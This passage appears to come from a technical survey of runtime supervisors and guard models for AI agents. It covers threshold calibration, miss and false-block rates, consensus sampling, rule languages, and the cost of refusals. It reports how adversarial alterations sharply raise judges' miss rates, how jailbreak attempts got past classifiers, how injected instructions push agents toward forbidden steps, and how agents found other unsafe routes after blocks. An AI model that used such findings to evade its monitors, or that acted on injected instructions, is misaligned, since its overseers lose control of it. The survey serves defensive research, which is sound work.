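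The choice of denominator also matters. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) calibrates a supervisor for agents that operate a phone, and bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. This requires only a labelled sample of ordinary actions, not a collection of known violations. But if 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a supervisor that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit. And if a supervisor allows only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed actions can be harmful under the same limit.

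The average error rate can also be low even when errors are frequent in the part of an action that matters most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the body of an email. In its data, about 12% of fields set a target, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit on errors across all fields therefore allows errors in about 8% of target fields, if all the errors occur there. In one test, a supervisor with a 10% limit had an overall error rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

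Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of field, but each type then needs enough examples of its own. They had 145 to 531 target fields for each of the six models they tested, which puts the floor between 0.2% and 0.7%, low enough for a 1% limit. They had at most 22 examples of fields containing credentials, such as passwords, and the floor for these averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They had to pool these fields with other high-risk ones, so the limit no longer applied to credentials alone. They also point out that fields from the same episode may resemble each other, which would make the effective number of examples smaller than the count.

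### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray tested calibration on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. The 97 instructions from users counted as compliant, and the 35 from attackers counted as violations. Twenty-three judges, including open, commercial and dedicated guard models, each rated the risk of every instruction from 0 to 100. Ray then split the instructions in half at random 500 times. For each split, Ray calibrated each judge on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves.

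With a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, and a perfect judge would have had to as well, because the target was below the floor. Half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, so the lowest possible target was 1/18 (5.6%) or 1/19 (5.3%).

A target of 10% is just above the floor. Multiplying 18 or 19 by 0.1 and rounding down gives 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any known violation. A single violation that the judge scores as harmless can therefore make the threshold low enough to block most compliant instructions. For Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that Ray used as the reference, the threshold blocked 78% of the compliant instructions, with a confidence interval from 66% to 90%, and missed 1% of the violations.

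Three more violations would have put 19 in each half and made the 5% target possible. But the threshold would still have been the lowest score, so the false-block rate would probably have been about as high. To lower that rate at the same target, the builder needs either a judge that gives violations clearly higher scores or enough examples that a few low-scoring violations can fall below the threshold.

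At a 20% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence bound on its miss rate was 26.4%, so the test was too small to confirm that the target had been met. Ray used four targets, for a total of 92 combinations of judge and target. The supervisor blocked everything in 24 of them, and the upper bound was within the target in 26. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the target but the bound was not.

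The task was hard partly because the judges saw only the instructions, not the tool calls or the history behind them, and some of the attacker's instructions contained nothing that revealed where they came from. Depending on the judge, a random violation scored above a random compliant instruction 66% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models were not consistently better.

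On an easier set of 60 labelled tool calls, good judges met the same 10% target while blocking far fewer compliant calls. Qwen2.5-7B blocked 3% of compliant calls and missed 6.4% of violations. The 3-billion-parameter version blocked 58% of compliant calls, and the half-billion-parameter version blocked all of them. All three met the target on average. Calibration makes a weak judge safe by making it block more, so the bound alone does not show that a supervisor is usable.

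### When someone can alter what the judge sees

An attacker who changes the text that the judge reads, without changing the action itself, breaks the exchangeability assumption. Ray's Theorem 5 adds a margin for this. Let η be the most that alterations of a limited size can raise the miss rate at any threshold. If the builder calibrated for a risk of δ over H steps, the probability that an episode contains a violation is at most

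δ + H · η

or 1, if that is smaller. To get back to δ, the builder has to calibrate each step to a miss rate of δ/H − η instead of δ/H. For one step, a 10% limit and a margin of 4 percentage points, the new target is 6%. For 50 steps and a 1% limit, a margin of just 0.01 points halves the target to 0.01% and doubles the number of known violations needed to 9,999. If η is as large as δ/H, the only option left under this method is to block everything.

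The measured increases are far larger than these margins. Ray made one fixed alteration to all 35 violations and compared 11 judges at a threshold of 50 out of 100. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges, including Gemma-2-9B, which went from 23% to 80%. The other three showed no clear change. Calibrating the threshold first did not prevent the effect. On the set of 60 tool calls, Ray calibrated Qwen2.5-3B for a 10% target, and the strongest alteration tested raised its miss rate from 3.7% to 88.9%.

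Combining two judges offered limited protection. On 34 selected violations, alterations raised the miss rate by 45 percentage points for one judge, 64 for the other, and 41 for a supervisor that blocked an output whenever either judge flagged it.

Such tests can show that a margin is too small but not that it is large enough, because an attacker may find a better alteration. The builder would need a proven upper limit on η, and Ray lists how to obtain one as an open problem.

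### Capping the probability of each output

Another kind of bound does not assume exchangeability and holds for every prompt, including one written by an attacker. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) pair the large model L with a much smaller guide model G. They train G only on texts about the permitted subject and don't give it the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot influence G's probabilities.

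Their algorithm, VALID, has a limit k on how far the two models may disagree per token, and a maximum number of attempts T. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

1. Draw an answer y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Release y if L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).
3. Otherwise draw again, and refuse to answer after T failed attempts.

For every prompt x, the probability that this system outputs a particular text y is then at most

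2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y)

The proof has two cases. If L(y | x) is more than 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), the system never releases y. Otherwise, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), and there are at most T attempts.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the idea with two answers to which L gives a probability of 0.1 per token. The guide gives 0.05 per token to the first answer, which is on the permitted subject, and 0.01 to the second, which is not. If k is 2, L's probability for each token may be up to four times the guide's, so the system releases the first answer, whose ratio is 2, and rejects the second, whose ratio is 10. If the second answer has ten tokens and T is 1, the probability that the system outputs it is at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker who makes L more likely to write the second answer only raises its ratio further above the limit.

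In a test on medical questions, L had 8 billion parameters and the guide 184 million. With T at 1 and a cap of 10⁻⁵ on every text in a set of answers about other subjects, the system rejected 15% of the medical answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% without the guide to 66.7% with this cap, and to 47.7% with a cap of 10⁻¹⁰.

The caps apply to individual texts, but an attacker usually doesn't care which wording of a forbidden answer comes out. Adding up the caps for all forbidden texts of N tokens gives 2ᵏᴺ · T times the guide's total probability of writing any of them. In the example, 2ᵏᴺ is about a million for ten tokens but more than 10⁶⁰ for 100 tokens, so at 100 tokens the sum would be useful only if the guide's total probability were below 10⁻⁶⁰, which nobody could measure. Emde and colleagues therefore report the largest cap in a sample of forbidden texts, which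 does not bound the total chance of a forbidden answer.

The guide also cannot detect whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer about tax returns, but a guide for tax advice might let it through as an answer to how often one should shower. It also does not reliably distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. A guide trained on messages to tradespeople would make the email assistant very unlikely to output a diagnosis. But if the assistant works for a clinic, diagnoses are a permitted subject, and the guide offers little protection against sending one to the wrong person.

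### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the trusted guide with several models, of which some may be malicious. The builder has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm needs to be able to sample from each model and to calculate the probability that each gives to any text. It runs for up to R rounds:

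1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Release y with probability A/B, where A is the average of the s smallest of these probabilities and B is the average of all k.
4. If it does not release y, start the next round, and refuse to answer after round R.

A round draws y with probability B and then releases it with probability A/B, so the chance that it outputs y is A. The s smallest probabilities cannot have a higher average than those of the s safe models. In each round, the chance of releasing any forbidden answer is therefore at most the average chance that a safe model would write one. Over all rounds,

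probability of a forbidden answer ≤ R × the average risk of the s safest models

The builder doesn't have to define which answers are forbidden, because the bound holds for any set of answers. It also covers dangers that no one could detect by inspecting the answer, such as a secret message hidden in an image.

Suppose two of three models are safe and would each write a certain forbidden text once in a million answers, while the third would write it 90% of the time. A round draws the text with a probability of about 0.3, but A is one in a million, so the algorithm almost always rejects the text.

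The number of rounds, R, also affects how often the algorithm refuses. The probability of a refusal is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum of A over all possible answers. This probability depends on how much the safe models overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of two models by adding up the smaller of their two probabilities for each answer. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm refuses with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 12% for 20 rounds and just under 1% for 44. If each safe model has a total risk of one in a million, 44 rounds raise the limit on the risk to 44 in a million.

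Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But with only 30 prompts, the confidence interval for the rate of bad images extends to 12%. The malicious source was also easy to catch, since it gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero.

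Consensus between models does not protect against a weakness they share. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that someone has planted in one model, than against attacks that succeed on many models at once. In the second case, the models assumed to be safe are not safe for that prompt. Small risks also accumulate over repeated requests. Although the selection rule is only a few lines of code, this supervisor is not small in computation, because each round requires an answer from one model and a calculation by all k.

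The greatest practical obstacle is that the overlap between two harmless models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, because they can express the same idea in so many ways. The algorithm then refuses almost every time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never refuses and identifies models that are unsafe for a given task. However, Kalai and colleagues show that a sampler of their kind that never refuses can, at best, limit the risk to a factor of 1/Z, which is very large when the overlap is small.

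Overlap is much higher when there are few possible answers. Three models deciding whether a transfer matches an invoice choose between yes and no, so safe models that usually agree have a large overlap. Models writing the body of an email can differ in far more ways.

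## Testing guard models against the required error rates

For a 50-step task with a 1% limit on the risk of a violation, a judge may miss at most 0.02% of violations at each step. In published tests, guard models have miss rates far above this. Most of these tests are also too small to confirm such a low rate, even for a guard that made no mistakes.

### How a guard model is built

Llama Guard, from 2023, is an early example of a guard model. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), it is a language model that receives a list of risk categories and a conversation, and follows an instruction to classify either the prompt or the answer. Many later guards work the same way.

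The developer of a guard starts with a policy text. The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has eight categories of harmful answers. One covers the unauthorised sharing of names, addresses, medical records and similar details. This is close to the email assistant's policy on personal data, but the guard cannot check recipients against the approved list unless the builder supplies that list.

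The developer then collects labelled examples. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on about 1.19 million prompts and answers, some written by people and some by models. To keep the guard from reacting to single words, the team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Larger Qwen models voted on the labels. Their votes agreed well but not perfectly with human labels on a sample, so some of the training labels were probably wrong.

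At run time, some guards output a risk score, which the supervisor compares with its threshold, and others output a label. Qwen3Guard labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so the builder can choose between two thresholds.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, available with 20 or 120 billion parameters, reads a policy that the builder supplies at run time and reasons about it before giving a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than an explanation. But *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The reasoning also takes a lot of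 time and computation. For a similar internal model, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content to check. This saves computation, but violations that the smaller classifiers miss never reach the large model.

### Guards for streamed text

A streaming guard scores every token as the model writes it. To train one, the developer has to know where each harmful answer becomes harmful. The Qwen Team had several models continue each answer from every possible stopping point. The team marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations from there were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token unsafe by itself.

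The resulting guards flag an answer only after classifying two tokens in a row as harmful, so a single stray classification does not stop the answer. Their F1 scores (explained below) were on average about two points lower than those of the versions that read whole answers. In about 86% of 813 answers, the first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. When the text also included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

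A streaming guard can do well in tests by judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues discovered this while developing HaloGuard 2.0, a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. In their first training set, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could usually get the label right without using the answer. They then tested it on 332 prompts, each with one safe answer and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged both answers in 46% of the pairs, neither in 40%, only the harmful one in 14%, and only the safe one in none. Both answers therefore got the same verdict in 86% of the pairs, which suggests that the verdicts depended mostly on the prompt.

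Such a guard would be little use to the email assistant, because the same user request can produce a compliant email or one that leaks a diagnosis. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on about 106,000 further answers, with each safe answer paired with a harmful answer to the same prompt. They then averaged the weights of the original guard and the retrained copy. This raised the average F1 score on six tests from 72.8% to 83.6%, but the averaged guard was worse than the retrained copy at detecting when an answer turns harmful.

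The guard takes about 22 milliseconds per token to check a single answer on an H100 data-centre graphics processor. Checking 64 answers at once takes barely longer, so the average falls to 0.37 milliseconds per token. Like SentGuard, the guard runs while the model writes, so it delays the answer only if it is slower than the model.

### Measured error rates

Most papers combine misses and false blocks into a single figure, the F1 score:

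F1 = 2 × violations caught / (2 × violations caught + violations missed + false blocks)

The F1 score alone does not show how many violations a guard misses. On a test with 100 violations and 100 compliant outputs, a guard would have an F1 score of 84% if it missed 5 violations and wrongly blocked 31 compliant outputs, or if it missed 27 violations and wrongly blocked one compliant output.

The versions of Qwen3Guard that judge whole answers have average F1 scores between 82.0% and 83.9% on seven English tests. OpenAI reports 82.9% for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, but on a different test, so we can't tell from these scores which guard is better. OpenAI also gave its guard several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the guard judged every policy correctly. The smaller version was right in 43.6% of cases and the larger one in 46.3%. These figures are hard to interpret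 without knowing the number of policies. For example, a guard that judged each of ten policies correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would score 43%.

Lenin and colleagues publish both error rates. The table shows them for HaloGuard 2.0, with the number of violations calculated from the size of each test.

| Test | Violations | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 200 | 7.0% | 0.0% |
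| SafeRLHF | about 3,300 | 21.1% | 17.7% |
| BeaverTails | about 1,730 | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| WildGuardTest | about 280 | 30.1% | 4.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 | about 390 | 7.9% | 27.0% |
| XSTest | about 80 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| All six | about 6,000 | 19.5% | 14.3% |

The guard and its thresholds are the same in every row, so the differences come from the texts and from how people labelled them. The rates may be lower than a builder would find on new texts, because Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on these six tests. They also used the guard's mistakes on the tests to design further training data, although they kept the test texts out of that data.

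IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 54.9% of 532 BeaverTails texts labelled safe. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports this figure and introduces a competing guard with 184 million parameters, which flagged 47.4% of the same texts. Granite Guardian did better than its competitor on three tests of mainly plainly harmful requests. IBM has since released version 4.1, which *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) cites.

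Anthropic measures how often its guard models, called Constitutional Classifiers, block real traffic. They are trained on artificial examples that a model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to *Exstill* (2026), the first version raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculated this cost from the lengths of 1,000 real exchanges.

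*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which adds only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. It uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads values the protected model has already computed while writing. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false blocks made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

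Such a probe needs the model's internal values, so a developer who can access the model only through a company's service cannot build one. *PGuard* (2026) therefore distinguishes "native" guards, which use these values, from "external" guards, which are separate models.

Real traffic shows how often a guard blocks outputs, but not how often it misses violations. To find the misses, a better judge would have to check the outputs that the guard let through.

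### Size, language and policy

Larger guards are not reliably better. In the Qwen Team's tests, going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised the average F1 score on English answers by 1.7 points, and going from 4 to 8 billion added 0.2. Among the streaming versions, the largest scored slightly lower than the middle one. On the same tests, Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 67.5%, below the 70.7% of its 8-billion-parameter predecessor. The two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard performed about equally on both public tests that OpenAI used.

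A larger guard can miss more violations than a smaller one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested two versions of Granite Guardian on a human resources policy. The 3-billion-parameter version missed 11.4% of violations and the 5-billion-parameter version missed 17.1%. The larger version still had the higher F1 score because a larger share of the texts it flagged were real violations, so a builder choosing by F1 would have picked the guard that missed more.

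Model size matters more in languages that are rare in the training data. On a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored between 90% and 92% in English. Across 30 less common languages, the smallest model averaged 72% and the largest 84%.

Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard on the same conversations in 17 languages. It missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. The false-block rate was also higher in Hindi than in English, 12.8% compared with 4.7%, so changing the threshold could not make the Hindi results as good as the English ones.

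A guard's score also depends on how closely its policy matches the policy used to label the test. When the largest Qwen3Guard counted controversial prompts as unsafe, it scored 91.4% on Aegis, a strictly labelled test, and 68.8% on OpenAI's more permissive test. When it counted them as safe, it scored 76.0% on Aegis and 81.3% on OpenAI's test. The Qwen Team's averages use whichever setting scored higher on each test, but a builder has to choose one setting before seeing the traffic. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each test raised their guard's average by about three points.

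Guards also fail on kinds of input they were not built for. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) presented 100 harmful requests in a form that two text-only guards could not read, and both let all of them through. A third guard could read the requests and blocked 99. But its block rate was only about 20 percentage points lower for harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, so a high block rate on harmful requests is weak evidence that a guard works well unless it is also tested on harmless ones.

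### Results under deliberate attack

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much different guards reduced the success rate of attacks. A guard with 86 million parameters reduced it by 54%, one with 7 billion by 80%, and one with 20 billion by 70%. All three together reduced it by 94%, leaving about 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the guards' misses had been independent, only about 3% would have been left, so an attack that fools one guard is evidently more likely to fool the others.

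*Exstill* reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. A fixed set of attacks is easier to defend against than people who adapt to the guard, so Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack their systems. The attackers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

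Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the previous generation, and one in about 198,000 attempts against the newest system. These figures are not miss rates, because a strategy that repeatedly got an answer to only one question would not count as a serious vulnerability. The vulnerability counts are also too small for fine comparisons. An intermediate system without the probe had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, so finding only one does not show that the newest system is stronger than the intermediate one.

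### Rules as an alternative

Explicit rules are another way to supervise agents. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before every bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while a whole run of the agent took 10 to 25 seconds.

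Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them for a person to inspect. In two categories, with 58 attempts, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked to write. Excluding those two categories, the rules failed to flag 31 of 364 attempts, or 8.5%. Of these 31, 22 concerned side channels, which leak information through something like a program's running time. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 attempts in that category. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged code and judged 58 of the 333 programs to be harmless.

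The rules did better in two other tests. Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a hazard category. With them, it carried out none, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With rules, a self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results only show that rules can stop dangers known in advance.

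Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model give some idea of how well rules work on new cases. They flagged 87% of the risky code but missed 29% of the robot's dangerous actions, and they prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule banned pouring any liquid, even onto houseplants. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. The software could easily detect both actions, but the rules did not correctly define when those actions were dangerous.

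The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the AgentSpec study as having a moderate risk of bias, a category for studies with clear methods but selected test cases and no independent replication. The survey covers 38 studies and gives seven of its nine main findings its lowest rating for certainty of evidence. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another, supervisors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly.

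### How many test violations are needed

Suppose a guard's true miss rate is p and a test contains n independent violations. The chance that the guard misses none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To confirm at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the builder needs a test that a guard with miss rate p would pass without a miss at most 5% of the time. This requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a miss rate of 0.02%, n is 14,978, so the guard must catch about 15,000 violations without a miss. If it misses one, the builder needs about 23,700 violations in total. A guard that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test. Even a guard with a true miss rate of 0.01%, half the permitted rate, would catch all 15,000 violations only about 22% of the time.

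The six tests in the HaloGuard table contain a total of about 6,000 violations. Even a guard that caught all of them would show only, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below about 0.05%. Smaller tests establish much less. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a guard that missed 6 of 369 violations (1.6%) in a test on the kind of text it was built for, so its true miss rate on such text could be as high as 3.2% at the same confidence level.

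The same calculation applies to false blocks, but compliant examples are much easier to collect. *BACGUARD* (2026), which tests a guard for access to web applications, generated 1,732 legitimate requests, found no false blocks, and gives an upper limit of 0.22% on the false-block rate. The formula above gives 0.17% because it uses a less cautious interval.

The violations also have to be independent. The multilingual test of HaloGuard contains about 4,800 harmful answers, but they are translations of fewer than 300 conversations. If a guard misses a subtle leak in the English version, it may well miss the same leak in French. In the worst case, a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 1%. The same problem arises when a builder expands a small set of leaked diagnoses by rewording them.

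Wrong labels also limit what these tests can confirm. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an earlier version of their guard had made on the benchmarks, and concluded that 19.4% involved a wrong label. That is about 600 wrong labels among some 12,000 answers, or about 5%. A test with so many wrong labels cannot confirm a miss rate of 0.02% unless people check every apparent miss and also look for violations labelled safe.

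A small test can still show that a guard misses too many violations. If the true miss rate were 0.02%, the chance of any miss among 250 violations would be just under 5%, so a single miss is enough to reject that rate at 95% confidence. All the miss rates in the HaloGuard table are hundreds of times higher than 0.02%, so the guard clearly falls short on those test texts at its published thresholds. A builder could set lower thresholds, but the guard would then block more compliant outputs, as Ray's 23 judges did.

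A benchmark can also show which of several guards makes fewer errors on the same texts, under the same policy and at stated thresholds. The exchangeability assumption fails for other languages, other policies and attackers who adapt to the guard, so the benchmark cannot establish a miss rate in those cases, however many violations it contains.

If only one step in 100 is a violation, a miss rate of 2% is enough for the same 50-step task, and a test on 149 independent violations can confirm that rate if the guard misses none. But a 2% miss rate is enough only while violations stay that rare, and an attacker can make them more common.

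## Measuring what supervision costs in useful behaviour

A supervisor's false-block rate does not measure what happens to the task after a block. Suppose the supervisor wrongly blocks the email assistant's message to a new plumber. The assistant may ask the user to approve the plumber and then send the message, propose the same message again and again, or give up. A builder therefore has to measure separately how many compliant actions the supervisor blocks, how many tasks the agent leaves unfinished, and how many extra model calls follow refusals.

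Blocked calls are the easiest to count, but retries inflate the figure. In a test reported in *LEANGUARD* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct forbidden actions. Most of the refused calls may also be harmless. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 episodes per condition, in which the supervisor refused 2.4 calls per episode when the agent had received an injected instruction and 4.6 when it had not. In a larger experiment with a scripted planner that did not know the policy, supervision added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

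A plain count also gives every blocked action equal weight. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead weights each forbidden action by how often an agent working towards the goal would use it, so forbidding an action the task never needs counts as no loss of usefulness. Its algorithm forbids one action at a time, choosing the one that reduces risk most per unit of usefulness lost, until the risk is below a limit.

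### When the most permissive supervisor costs more

When agents try again after a refusal, the most permissive supervisor can hinder them more than a stricter one, as a small example from Gu and Zhu shows.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal directly or by a detour through a room. In the room, it can take the exit, which leads to the goal, or a forbidden step. The room is safe, so the most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and blocks only the forbidden step. A stricter supervisor also blocks the detour. Let a be the probability that the agent proposes the detour at the start, and b the probability that it proposes the forbidden step each time it makes a proposal in the room. Every proposal takes one model call, whether or not the supervisor allows it.

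Under the most permissive supervisor, the first call always succeeds. With probability a it leads into the room, where the agent needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average before it proposes the exit. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the expected number of calls is

1 + a/(1 − b) = 1 + 0.3/0.1 = 4

Under the stricter supervisor, the agent stays at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes

1/(1 − a) = 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43

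calls. The most permissive supervisor refuses 2.7 proposals on average and the stricter one 0.43. The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls whenever b is greater than a, and its advantage has no upper limit.

| Probability b of proposing the forbidden step | Expected calls, most permissive supervisor | Expected calls, stricter supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
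| 0.9 | 4 | 1.43 |
| 0.99 | 31 | 1.43 |

The most permissive supervisor refuses the fewest proposals at any one point, but it loses more useful behaviour overall because it lets the agent reach a state where the agent keeps proposing a forbidden step. An injected instruction to take that step could push b close to 1 if it stays in the agent's context.

In practice, a limit on model calls turns some of these retries into unfinished tasks. With a limit of N calls, the agent fails under the most permissive supervisor if it enters the room and then proposes the forbidden step on every remaining call, which has probability abᴺ⁻¹. Under the stricter supervisor, it fails only if it proposes the detour on all N calls, which has probability aᴺ. With ten calls, the probabilities are about 12% and 0.0006%.

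### Gu and Zhu's threshold rule

To find the supervisor that hinders the agent least, Gu and Zhu start from the most permissive safe and nonblocking one and remove further actions from it. They need an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action in each situation. Let J(M) be the lowest expected number of further calls needed to finish from situation M, and let Mₜ be the situation after action t. Allowing t costs one call plus J(Mₜ). Refusing it also costs one call, but leaves the agent in M, with J(M) still to come. The supervisor should therefore allow t exactly when

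J(Mₜ) ≤ J(M)

In the example, J is 10 in the room and 1.43 at the start, so the rule blocks the detour. If the builder counts only refusals, an allowed call adds nothing to the total and the condition becomes J(Mₜ) ≤ J(M) + 1. When allowing and refusing an action give the same total, the rule allows it. The resulting supervisor is the most permissive of those that hinder the agent least.

The values of J depend on which actions the supervisor allows, so the builder has to solve for both together. This takes time polynomial in the number of reachable situations, and a separate program can check the solution without repeating the search.

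For the software-release agent, the rule can determine the order of two checks. The agent has to run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it asks for approval. Gu and Zhu assume that an injected "deploy now" makes the agent request a premature deployment with probability h, but only when the tests have run and the scan has not. Otherwise it proposes the scan. If the tests run first, the agent then needs 1/(1 − h) calls on average to get to the scan. If the scan runs first, it needs 1/0.85 calls to get to the tests. But forcing the scan to come first means waiting for the agent to propose it, which takes 1/0.425 calls. Forcing the order is worthwhile when

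1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425

This holds when h exceeds 43/60, or about 72%. With h at 90%, the premature requests lead to 4.4 extra refusals per run under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the refined one. With h at 98%, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2. If the agent makes premature requests equally often after either check, changing the order has no benefit.

A wrong estimate of the agent's habits cannot make this supervisor unsafe, because the rule only removes actions that an already safe supervisor would allow. It can, however, increase the number of calls the agent needs. If the builder estimates a as 0.5 and b as 0.99 when they are actually 0.99 and 0.01, the rule blocks the detour, although the agent almost always proposes it and would leave the room without trouble. The agent then needs 100 calls on average, compared with 2 under the most permissive supervisor.

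### Agents that react to refusals

These calculations assume that after a refusal, the agent chooses its next proposal with the same probabilities as before. The expected costs and the threshold rule depend on this assumption, but the safety proof does not. The result that the agent eventually finishes also depends on the assumption, because without it the agent could repeat one refused call forever.

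In this example, the comparison depends heavily on what we assume the agent does after a refusal. If the agent never repeats a refused proposal, the most permissive supervisor needs 1.57 calls on average and the stricter one 1.3, so most of the difference disappears. If the agent gives up after its first refusal, it fails in 27% of runs under the most permissive supervisor and in 30% under the stricter one, which reverses the ranking.

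Real models differ widely in how they react. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave six agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse. The tool's refusals raised the share of questions the models declined to answer from 24% to 84% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. This spread suggests that a builder cannot assume one model will react like another, although a failed search is not the same as a blocked action.

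Agents retry blocked calls less often when the supervisor explains its refusals. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, explanations cut the number of blocked calls across five models from 983 to 719, and agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. An explanation helps less if it doesn't include what to do instead. *MENTOR* reports that agents under another guard, DynaGuard, often repeated a blocked call and got the same explanation, because the guard's judge received only the calls that had run. When MENTOR's own shield blocks a call, it returns an exact call that it would allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call.

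But explanations conflict with another of Gu and Zhu's assumptions, that the supervisor hides the list of permitted actions. An agent that knew the list could change its proposals to fit, and the calculated loss of useful behaviour would no longer apply. Refusals can also leak information, though an attacker who could see the whole list would not need to probe for it. An injected instruction can make the agent try a protected action, infer something from the refusal and pass it on in a later, permitted call.

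Some products limit retries by involving the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a classifier checks each tool call. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. For a similar product, Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. That figure measures inconvenience to the user, not how many calls the agent wasted or how many tasks it failed.

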